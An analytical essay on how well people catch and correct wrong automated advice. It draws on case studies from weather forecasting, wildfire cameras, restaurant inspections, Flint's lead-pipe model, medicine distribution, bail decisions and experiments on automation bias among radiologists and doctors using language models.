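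The study's temperature records come closer to a real test of overrides because they include the automated forecast, the forecaster's change and the observed temperature. Small changes were common and reduced the error by about 5 per cent. Changes of 8 degrees Fahrenheit or more were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15 per cent. This is evidence that people can recognise when an automated forecast is badly wrong. The evidence is weaker because the automated forecast was a standard statistical product based on GFS and forecasters could see better guidance, so some of their best corrections may have come from another model.

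Novak and colleagues warn against generalising from two weather variables and two years of detailed comparison, and the models have changed greatly since 2012. Forecasters can still outperform the models on a given day. In the Weather Prediction Center's daily ranking, *Object-Oriented QPF Verification (MODE)*, the forecasters scored 0.207 for the 24 hours ending on the morning of 18 July 2026. The best model scored 0.186, and AI versions of the European and American global models scored 0.079 and 0.069. This suggests that success with hurricane tracks doesn't automatically carry over to summer rain, though one day can't establish a trend.

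Human forecasters seem to be adding less accuracy than they used to. Their hurricane track forecasts may already be less accurate than the best model's, though their hurricane wind forecasts are still at least as accurate. Rain is harder to judge because the detailed comparison is old.

Automation also risks deskilling forecasters. Novak and colleagues cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart's argument that forecasters who leave more and more to automation may lose the ability to recognise the unusual day when they should step in. They recommend starting from the best guidance, showing forecasters their results soon afterwards and encouraging changes only when confidence is high. The forecaster then leaves most numbers alone and concentrates on the few that look wrong, which is a form of selective review where a person chooses the cases.

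### Cameras that look for wildfires

People who review wildfire camera alarms have a narrower job than forecasters. The software flags possible smoke, and a person decides whether it is real. Unlike an earthquake alert, a smoke alert leaves time for a person to check it first.

ALERTCalifornia, run by the University of California San Diego, has more than 1,200 cameras on peaks, towers and rooftops. Each camera makes a full turn every two minutes and takes twelve photographs per turn. Software compares the images to look for a growing column of smoke. According to KESQ, a Californian television station, the software classes a likely column as an "anomaly" and notifies a dispatch or intelligence centre, where a person takes over.

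The state fire agency, CAL FIRE, has 21 of these command centres. One of its officials told the Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* that trained staff review and validate every alert before it goes further. The Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023) describes a battalion chief who woke shortly before three in the morning to a text message that an anomaly in the chief's area "has been confirmed". This is human-in-the-loop oversight in the strict sense, since the cameras can't send out a fire engine by themselves.

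Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* gives CAL FIRE's results for 2024:

| | Fires | Share of all fires |
|---|---|---|
| All wildfires in CAL FIRE's area | 7,553 | 100% |
| Picked up by the cameras | 1,668 | 22% |
| Picked up before anyone called 911 | 636 | 8% |

CAL FIRE quotes the last figure as 38 per cent, which is its share of the fires that the cameras picked up. In 2023, CBS News reported that AI had detected 40 per cent of fires since 10 July before a 911 call, and this was presumably also a share of the fires on camera. The system detects about one in twelve of all fires before the public reports them.

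But the cameras may be most useful for those fires. At 2:33 one July morning, a camera raised an alert for a fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. The command centre confirmed the fire and sent engines, and crews put it out before it spread beyond an area thirty feet square. In a city, by contrast, people with phones report a fire almost as soon as it starts.

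Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) reports a higher count for another network, Alert West, which has about 1,800 cameras and alerted officials to more than 900 new fires in California in 2025 before the public reported them. The two totals come from different platforms and years, so the difference between them doesn't measure improvement.

None of these totals includes false alarms, so they can't be used to work out whether staff dismiss one alert or fifty for each real fire. Dust, mist and passing clouds can all set off the software, and engineers had to train it to ignore steam from a geothermal field north of San Francisco. The ratio of false alarms to real fires determines how much work the confirmation step takes and how soon a tired dispatcher starts to expect alerts to be false.

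The totals don't show how long confirmation takes either. An Oregon fire-camera official told Axios that "even two seconds makes a difference", and by that standard the delay from any human check matters. Still, a camera may need up to two minutes to turn to the right hillside, and a dispatcher who can zoom in on a picture probably needs less time than that. Sending engines up a mountain road after a dust cloud would take far longer than checking and leave fewer crews for the next real fire. A command centre could measure the delay by recording when each fire's alert, confirmation and dispatch occurred.

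Dispatchers can also dismiss real smoke. A 911 call comes first for most of the fires that the cameras detect, so in daytime a caller would often correct a mistaken dismissal. At 2:33 in the morning there may be no caller, which leaves only the dispatcher's judgement. According to CBS News, the system learns to tell dust from smoke through staff corrections, so if staff mark faint smoke as dust, the software may also become less likely to report the next faint plume.

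The 636 early detections show how often the cameras and staff together were faster than the public. They don't measure how many errors were caught, because that would require checking later whether each alert, including those staff dismissed, came from a real fire. The remaining 5,885 fires never reached a dispatcher through the cameras. Some began at the bottom of a canyon, out of the cameras' view, and the software may have missed others that were within view.

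### Animal photographs and forest clearings

Wildlife researchers have millions of images to review but, unlike fire dispatchers, are in no hurry. They strap cameras to trees, and a sensor triggers a picture whenever something warm moves past. Software labels each picture with a species. Under selective review, people label only the pictures for which the software's confidence is below a threshold.

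In 2018, Norouzzadeh and colleagues tested software that labels wildlife photographs and leaves the uncertain ones to people. They used 3.2 million photographs from the Serengeti in Tanzania, most of which showed no animal. Volunteers had already labelled the collection with 96.6 per cent accuracy. With its confidence threshold set to match that accuracy, the software could label 99.3 per cent of the photographs alone, leaving about 22,000 for people. The researchers estimated that this would save more than eight years of full-time work.

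An accuracy of 96.6 per cent across the other 3.18 million pictures would still mean about 108,000 wrong labels that nobody checks. Errors like these hardly matter for a count of wildebeest, but they can ruin the result for a rare species. As an invented example, suppose a survey takes 200 pictures of a rare cat and the software confidently labels 60 of them as a common one. The overall accuracy would barely change, but the survey would lose nearly a third of its records of the rare cat, and the people who label the doubtful pictures would never see the mistakes. Researchers can guard against this by sending every possible sighting of a rare species to a person and checking a random sample of the confident labels.

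A threshold chosen in one place may also fail in another. Tabak and colleagues found in 2019 that software trained on pictures from the United States correctly identified 98 per cent of animals in new pictures from the same sites, but 82 per cent in pictures from Canada. Both studies measured how well the software's labels matched existing human labels. Neither tested how many wrong labels reviewers would correct when shown the software's suggestions. Volunteers supplied most of the Serengeti labels, so when the software makes the same mistake as the volunteers, its answer can count as correct.

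The first check on a satellite deforestation alert is usually another satellite pass. The University of Maryland's GLAD system, for instance, treats a newly detected clearing as provisional until later images also show that the trees are gone. This removes many false alarms caused by cloud or haze, but the clearing may grow during the delay.

A confirmed alert shows only that trees have disappeared. The landowner may have had a permit to cut them, or a storm may have blown them down. In Brazil, the MapBiomas Alerta project validates alerts from several satellite systems. Its analysts compare sharper images from before and after the event, redraw the edges of the clearing, and overlay the new outline on land registers, protected areas and cutting permits. Their report gives the environmental agency the clearing's date and area, and often the registered property it falls on. The agency then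 decides whether to send inspectors or to ban use of the land without visiting it.

These checks protect people from wrongful penalties, but they don't find clearings that the satellites missed. A project's total of confirmed alerts reflects the analysts' judgments, so it doesn't show how often those judgments were right.

One field experiment (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) did measure an outcome, forest loss, in 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. In some of them, trained and paid local monitors received satellite alerts and walked out to inspect the sites. Those communities lost about half as much forest as the others in the first year, though the difference was much smaller in the second. The experiment tested alerts, training, pay and patrols together, so the effect can't be credited to the monitors' checks alone.

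### Outbreak signals

To detect outbreaks, the World Health Organization's EIOS system (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) collects news articles, official notices and other public posts in many languages. It groups duplicates and sorts the reports by disease and place, and analysts then read the grouped reports. A headline about a "mystery illness" may come from a republished old story, or it may describe food poisoning at a wedding or the start of an epidemic. If the analysts think a signal might be serious, WHO asks the country's government to verify it, and the government has 24 hours under international rules to give a first reply.

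In 2018, WHO was tracking about 7,000 signals a month. Around 300 of these (4%) led to follow-up, 30 to an investigation and 10 to a full risk assessment. If each signal took three minutes to read, 7,000 would take 350 hours, the work of at least two full-time analysts. Because so few signals need follow-up, analysts may also become more likely to miss a real threat, a tendency known as the prevalence effect.

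Many of the other 6,700 signals were probably true reports of small outbreaks that local doctors could handle, so it would be wrong to call the whole group false. The figures measure workload and don't show how many serious events were among the signals that analysts set aside. To look for missed events, an evaluator could take a list of outbreaks that laboratories later confirmed and check whether and when the software collected a report of each one, and what the analyst decided.

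On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, issued an alert about pneumonia cases in Wuhan that turned out to be Covid-19, and rated its importance at three out of five. Marjorie Pollack, an editor at ProMED, an email service for disease specialists, had heard about the cases from a contact and spent several hours looking for confirmation. Her report went out about half an hour after HealthMap's alert and made the danger much clearer.

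EIOS picked up the story on 31 December. WHO asked the Chinese authorities about it on 1 January and received information on 3 January. Most of the delay came after the analysts noticed the signal, while they waited for the government to answer, so a faster program or a more attentive analyst would have saved hours at best.

In other outbreaks, the software has had almost nothing to analyze. Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, and local health workers who investigated the early deaths suspected cholera. Laboratories didn't identify the virus until March 2014. An analyst could have judged every signal correctly during those months and still missed the epidemic.

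## Do people improve advice on where to send inspectors, crews and medicines?

Restaurant inspectors, unlike weather forecasters, see the results of only some of their choices, because nobody checks the kitchens they skip. In 2016, Boston's inspection department partly solved this problem by having inspectors write down their own choices before showing them the choices a computer had made.

### Restaurant inspections in Boston

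Boston's 20 to 30 inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but reached only about 40 per cent of them, so it mattered which ones they chose. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, evaluated an eight-week trial of three ranked lists:

- Inspectors ranked restaurants in their own neighbourhoods in the order in which they planned to visit them.
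- A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations.
- A machine-learning model used past violations and data from the review site Yelp.

The department shuffled the top-ranked restaurants from all three lists into a single schedule for each inspector and asked the inspectors to visit them in order.

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a preliminary draft of the study by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, compares restaurants using the department's violation scores. A minor violation counts as 1 point, a critical one as 2 and a direct risk of food poisoning as 5. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 points. Restaurants that the algorithms picked averaged about 5 points more, equal to one extra violation of the most serious kind. The team describes this as over 50 per cent more violations. The simple average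 did about as well as the machine-learning model, though the sample was too small to rule out a large difference between them.

The inspectors mostly kept to their own choices:

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% |
| Machine-learning model only | 108 | 27% |

Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the department didn't tell inspectors that algorithms had made two of the lists. It said only that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations.

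When the city asked inspectors why they had departed from the schedule, they gave many reasons, most often distance. But an algorithm's pick was often closer than the restaurant they went to next. The restaurants they chose were also not significantly more overdue for a visit, and were no more popular or prone to serious violations. Kim and colleagues conclude in the published version that inspectors overrode the lists partly to serve other aims, but did not improve outcomes.

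The inspectors seemed to have rules of thumb. People involved in the trial said that inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The restaurants on the inspectors' lists had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those on the algorithms' lists.

The size of the algorithms' advantage is uncertain. Inspectors visited fewer than sixty of the restaurants that only an algorithm had picked, and the ones they skipped may have been cleaner. Inspectors also knew which restaurants they had chosen themselves, and may have inspected the others more thoroughly. A long record of violations can also result from a strict inspector as well as from a dirty kitchen.

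Inspectors may also have wanted to avoid sending most of the week's visits to immigrant-owned restaurants, an aim that the draft's checks on distance, delay, severity and popularity don't cover. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft, found that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. Avoiding that concentration might have been reasonable even if it meant finding fewer violations, but nobody recorded whether any inspector had this aim.

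All 55 inspection departments that Kim and colleagues interviewed gave their inspectors considerable discretion. One manager gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier when the season starts and may fall behind on hygiene. A model trained on past violations could easily miss that. But inspectors with this discretion can also ignore advice altogether. In one department that offered recommendations, 39 per cent of the 36 inspectors had never used them.

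### Lead pipes in Flint

In Flint, Michigan, a mayor and a contractor overrode the advice for the whole city at once. Flint had switched its drinking water to the Flint River in 2014 without treating it properly, and the water drew lead out of old pipes. The city then had to replace the lead service lines, which connect houses to the water main, but its records of where they lay were wrong nearly half the time.

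Computer scientists, many of them volunteers, built a model that estimated each home's chance of having a lead line, mainly from its age, value and location. Crews followed its predictions through 2017. In 2018 a new contractor, the engineering firm AECOM, dropped the model. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* gives the totals:

| Period | Homes checked | Homes with pipes to replace | Share |
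|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2017, with the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 71% |
| 2018 to mid-December, without it | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |

Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, put the price of replacing a line at $5,000 and the price of digging a hole that turns up copper at $3,000. If crews find lead in a share r of their digs, each replacement therefore costs

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1) dollars.

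At the earlier rate that comes to about $6,300, and at the 2018 rate to about $22,200.

Dropping the model explains only part of the fall. The first crews had worked in the areas with the most lead, which left less to find, and the city turned out to have fewer lead lines than people had thought. But plenty of lead remained where the model predicted it. Between January and August 2018, crews found lead at 156 of the 163 homes where they dug in the Fifth Ward, and at 46 of 1,220 in the Second Ward.

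Webb and colleagues built the model, so they had an interest in showing that it worked. They compared its predictions, made before 2018, with what crews then found in each voting precinct. Crews dug 1,565 times in the five precincts with the most digging and 74 times in the five with the highest predicted rates of lead. In the heavily dug precincts, the model predicted about 300 lead lines and crews found about 130. It therefore overestimated the lead in places it rated as fairly safe, which is less dangerous than underestimating it. The builders are also the source for the early work's success rate of 80 to 82 per cent, which Eric Schwartz gives in Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, and for the recovery to nearly that rate after the city went back to the model in 2019.

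AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, told Route Fifty that the firm had received only a "heat map" of the city. Schwartz says the model's builders offered a score for every address and that Wong did not answer five emails. The old and new teams never overlapped, because the city signed AECOM's contract almost three months late. So part of this "override" may have been a failed handover rather than a considered decision to reject the model's advice.

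The rest was deliberate. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews in every ward, and later at every house on the blocks they visited, because residents complained that crews had done a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. Officials had dismissed complaints about the water for years, and Wong thought that people would not trust a computer's prediction that their pipes were safe. They had some reason for doubt, since in 2018 crews found lead in lines that had looked like copper through the small holes dug by a cheaper method. Weaver ordered full excavations from then on. A family with a predicted risk of 5 per cent could also reasonably want its pipes checked.

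Schwartz supported the plan to check every line, and the dispute was mainly about which to check first. A city that plans to dig everywhere can still start with the homes most likely to have lead pipes. The only people worse off are those who wait longer to learn that their pipes are copper. Under Weaver's order of work, thousands of families learned this early, while others drank water from lead pipes for longer. After the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, the city agreed to return to using the model.

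### Demand forecasts that planners change by hand

Companies that ship medicines, food or household goods usually start with a statistical forecast of demand, which a planner then changes. In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies with what customers later bought. At three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average.

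But the average combined large changes, which tended to help, with small ones, which often did harm. A planner who cuts a forecast by half probably knows something specific, such as the loss of a big customer. A planner who changes it by 3 per cent may only want to feel involved, and each change takes time.

Downward changes also helped much more often than upward ones, which suggested a bias towards optimism. In a health department, the pressure to adjust upwards would come from fear of running out. That fear is a good reason to hold a reserve, but it doesn't mean more patients will come. Raising Clinic 12's forecast to be safe would also take doses from other clinics.

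Fildes and Goodwin later followed one pharmaceutical company for 15 years. Its managers believed they relied heavily on their statistical system, but they overrode it for most forecasts. Overriding it took a lot of their time and often made the forecasts less accurate, but they kept doing it. These were commercial sales forecasts, so they can't show how well a district pharmacist would do with malaria drugs.

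### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone gives free medicines to pregnant women and children under five, and delivers the medicines to health facilities every quarter. Until 2023 officials calculated the quantities with a spreadsheet, and district pharmacists changed them heavily because they thought the spreadsheet misjudged what facilities needed. Officials estimated that about 42 per cent of facilities' requests went unfilled, sometimes while other facilities had more than they could use.

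*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. A model predicts how much of each product each facility will need, using patterns from places with good records to fill gaps elsewhere. A second program then divides the national stock to minimize unmet need. The government tried the system in five of the country's 16 districts, selected at random.

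Nobody records the patients a clinic turns away, so the team measured how much medicine patients received. Consumption in the five districts was 19 per cent higher than the team estimated it would have been without the system. A separate comparison, with products the government was still distributing the old way, gave an increase of 18 per cent. The government then extended the system to the whole country.

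Planners could change any quantity, and did so when, for example, the data were out of date or they wanted a larger reserve of some item. But they changed little. Recommended and actual allocations overlapped completely in one district and by 89 per cent in the district that departed furthest from the recommendations.

Chung and colleagues estimate that consumption rose by 37 per cent where districts complied with the advice, compared with 19 per cent overall, and infer that compliance was generally beneficial. The estimated increases behind the two percentages are almost identical, at 0.115 and 0.116 on the team's scale. The percentages differ because the team divided by different baselines, so the gap doesn't show that overrides wasted half of the gain. With only five districts, and with logistical and communication problems causing much of the non-compliance, the study can't separate good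 overrides from bad ones. It does show that a better tool with light adjustment did better than a poor one with heavy adjustment.

High agreement between officials and the software is also hard to interpret by itself. Chung says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI* that local officials feared the tool might replace them or leave them responsible if something went wrong. An official who fears being held responsible might follow the software closely because that choice is easier to defend.

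People contributed more visibly before the system made its first recommendation. The researchers were unsure whether to favour rural clinics or larger facilities. In *Behind the Paper*, an account of the fieldwork, one of them describes visiting small clinics and finding that they were often unreliable or closed, so patients in urgent need travelled to bigger ones. The national agency also wanted larger facilities to have priority. If the design had not accounted for this, pharmacists would have had to correct the recommendations by hand every quarter, for every closed clinic they knew about.

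### Border tests in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece had far too few Covid-19 tests for everyone arriving. From 6 August to 30 October, a system called Eva decided whom to test. It used each traveller's country, region, age and gender, along with the results of recent tests. According to Medical Xpress (2021), Greece tested about 17 per cent of an estimated 41,830 households a day, or roughly 7,100. At 30 seconds each, approving these choices would have taken officials about 59 hours a day.

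Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta explain in *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System* that Eva had to find infected travellers and estimate how common the virus was among arrivals from each place. The estimates informed the national travel rules, as INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions* notes. Officials could therefore concentrate on a few consequential decisions, such as whether to impose stricter requirements on everyone arriving from a given country, and leave thousands of small ones to the software.

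Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) reports that Greece's Eva system found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on countries' published figures. Eva's builders made these comparisons by estimating what the other policies would have caught, which Greece didn't run alongside Eva.

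Case-by-case overrides could have done harm here that no reviewer would have noticed. Eva deliberately tested some travellers because it had little data about them. An airport official with a queue of passengers and a shortage of tests might see a swab for a family from an apparently safe country as a waste. Most of those families would have been healthy, so cancelling their tests would usually have seemed right, but it would have made Eva slower to detect a new outbreak in their country. The Flint builders had faced the same problem, because crews were digging only where they expected lead. The builders asked for cheap exploratory digs across the city to correct the model's estimates for everywhere else.

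### Stanford's first vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The list included some senior staff working from home but only seven of the roughly 1,300 residents, the trainee doctors treating Covid patients on the wards. The residents protested, and Stanford apologised and changed the plan.

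MIT Technology Review reported that the formula, which used no machine learning, added up points for factors such as age and the rate of infection in a person's job and department. Residents scored low on age because they were young, and low on location because they rotate between departments and had no fixed one to enter.

A reviewer who read all 5,000 names would have had trouble spotting this, because the mistake was in who was missing, and every name on the list belonged to a real employee with a correctly calculated score. A table with one row for each type of job would have revealed the mistake in seconds to anyone who knew what residents do. The formula's designers could also have tested it on an invented 29-year-old resident on a Covid ward, or Stanford could have shown the draft list to the chief residents, who would very likely have noticed the problem.

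The residents wrote to Stanford's leaders that, as they understood it, the error had been found two days before the release and the leaders had decided not to revise the plan. If they were right, better detection would not have helped, because the people who knew of the error either couldn't stop the release or chose not to.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

The most careful measurement of overrides comes from criminal courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large American city, who decided in 37,855 cases whether to release a defendant before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 per cent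 of those recommended for detention.

Judging these overrides is difficult for the same reason as in Boston. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody sees whether detention was necessary, just as nobody sees inside a restaurant that inspectors skip. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this in three steps:

1. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so on average each judge faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results show roughly how that whole group behaves when free.
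2. From these results the team estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm alone had picked whom to release.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge who was simply more lenient would not look less accurate.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

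These successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They apparently used different information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, so the other information they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that the additional information they considered only added noise.

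In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors, including race. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released fewer unrelated defendants, while the better judges showed no such change.

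Bail decisions are easier to study than most public-health decisions because the law gives judges a single aim and courts record whether released defendants meet it. The results may not carry over to decisions with several aims. The algorithm that outperformed the judges was a fairly simple points system.

### What useful overrides have in common

A good override usually starts from a relevant fact that the software doesn't have. For example, a judge may know that a defendant has an untreated addiction, a sales planner may know that a customer has left, and a restaurant inspector may know that the baseball season opens on Friday. In the vaccine example, the fact is a nurse's report that Clinic 31's refrigerator is empty. The Boston inspectors' rules about chains and older businesses were mostly a different way of weighing information that a database could already hold, and the algorithms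 did better there.

Such facts tend to justify big changes. In the Weather Prediction Center's temperature records, too, forecasters' rare large changes reduced the error by a bigger share than their frequent small ones. The size of a change probably reflects the information behind it and has no value without that information, so a rule that planners should make large changes would be a mistake.

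An override that changes the goal should be judged on whether the official had the authority to choose the new goal and whether the plan achieved it at a reasonable cost. Accuracy is the wrong test, because Weaver could have accepted all of the Flint model's predictions and still sent crews to every ward. Those questions are much easier to ask when the official says openly that the goal has changed. In Flint, saying so might also have made it clear sooner that the city could check every home and still start with the ones most likely to need new pipes.

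When the software's error affects a whole group, such as Stanford's residents or Sierra Leone's closed clinics, correcting the formula is better than overriding its results one at a time. A reviewer who moved one resident up from the bottom of Stanford's list would have left nearly 1,300 others there.

Identifying which people make good overrides is much harder. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm but generally could not reliably identify them. Override frequency didn't help, since the better and weaker judges overrode at similar rates. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override would not know whom to choose, and a health department with two pharmacists and no record of which clinics ran short would have even less evidence. Outside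 pressure doesn't seem to improve overrides either. Judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before a contested election, with little change in misconduct, and went back to normal soon afterwards.

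## How often do clinicians and caseworkers notice wrong advice?

The best measurements of how often people catch wrong advice come from medicine, because researchers there can plant the errors themselves and so know how many there were to catch. They can take a mammogram from a woman whose diagnosis is already certain, attach a wrong suggestion to it, and count how many radiologists accept it. In other fields, it can be impossible to tell whether the advice was wrong. Boston's inspectors never learned what was in the kitchens they skipped, and no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

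The results apply to flood barriers and vaccine deliveries only by analogy. A radiologist has the evidence on the screen, while the pharmacist who approves 50 doses for Clinic 31 would have to phone someone to look in the refrigerator. Participants in the experiments also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, so they may take less care than they would in ordinary medical work. But they see far more errors than a working system would make, which, given the prevalence effect, probably makes them more alert than a reviewer who sees one error a month.

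### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested category beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

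| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists caught, and even the most experienced group missed more than half. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes any benefit from correct ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of the images correctly with no suggestion, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and the correct ones raised it by 20. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not treat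 the figures as an estimate for routine screening, where AI systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

In an eye-tracking study from the same review, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 breast examinations both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. These misses are errors of omission. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that a missing prompt can mislead people as badly as a wrong one.

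Experience protected readers against wrong advice much better in an experiment at Ankara University. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Some estimates fitted the case and others were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Trainees in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3 per cent of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3 per cent of those with a wrong one. Fourth- and fifth-year trainees did so in 90.7 per cent of cases with a sound estimate and 89.3 per cent of those with a wrong one.

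The difference in task probably explains why the senior trainees were misled so much less than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The trainees read written reports that already described what the scan showed, so anyone who understood the description could see that the estimate didn't fit. A radiologist with only an image has to find the abnormality first. The senior trainees did notice the mismatch, since their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale when its estimate was wrong. The juniors' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. Each group had only ten trainees, and because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results, two radiologists decided the correct answers by agreement.

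People may be no more likely to accept wrong advice from a machine than from another person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Advice from language models

When a language model gives reasons for a diagnosis, they might help a doctor find a mistake, or they might make the mistake more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using such models and checking their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations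 for half the doctors and left the recommendations unchanged for the other half.

Doctors offered unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and named the right main diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases. Those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent and named the right main diagnosis in 76.1 per cent. These averages cover all six cases, although the planted errors affected the advice for only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors offered faulty advice got the main diagnosis right in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

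Wrong advice still sometimes misled these doctors despite their training. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

A doctor who changes an answer after reading a model's advice may be correcting a mistake rather than showing automation bias. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. The right answer to the first question was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12 per cent initially chose it. Most chose a stress test within two or three days. After the doctors saw GPT-4's advice, their average score over four questions rose by 18 percentage points.

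In May 2024, the team gave the same case to a later version of ChatGPT, which sometimes recommended the stress test. A doctor who had already chosen that test would have had little reason to reconsider after seeing the same recommendation. Automation bias isn't needed to explain such an error, because the doctor made the mistake independently of the model.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how often that happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but in 120 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. The researchers added no errors. They selected difficult cases, and the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of them:

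| | Wrong suggestions | Doctor's first diagnosis matched |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion visible | 51 | 29 (57%) |
| Suggestion hidden | 47 | 19 (40%) |

Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong suggestion made the same mistake in 57 per cent of these cases, compared with 40 per cent when the suggestion was hidden. Only the difference could be due to seeing the advice. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, it was 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 37, and was not statistically significant.

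Doctors still did better overall with the assistant, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with it and 65 per cent without. The gain seemed to come almost entirely from the hardest cases, and doctors did slightly worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter. This pattern calls for some caution because the team defined hard cases as those that unaided doctors got wrong in the same study. Doctors would have got some of those cases wrong by bad luck, so results for them would have looked better with the assistant whatever it did. The team's affiliations also include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

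Many newer systems show their sources so that doctors can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested one called CORA in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease and displays the passages behind its answer. Forty-six doctors answered 16 questions each. For every question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and gave a final answer. CORA's own answers were wrong in about one decision in eight.

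The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The more worrying cases are the 48 in which the doctor had started with the right answer and CORA disagreed. Doctors kept their answer in 31 of these. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support it.

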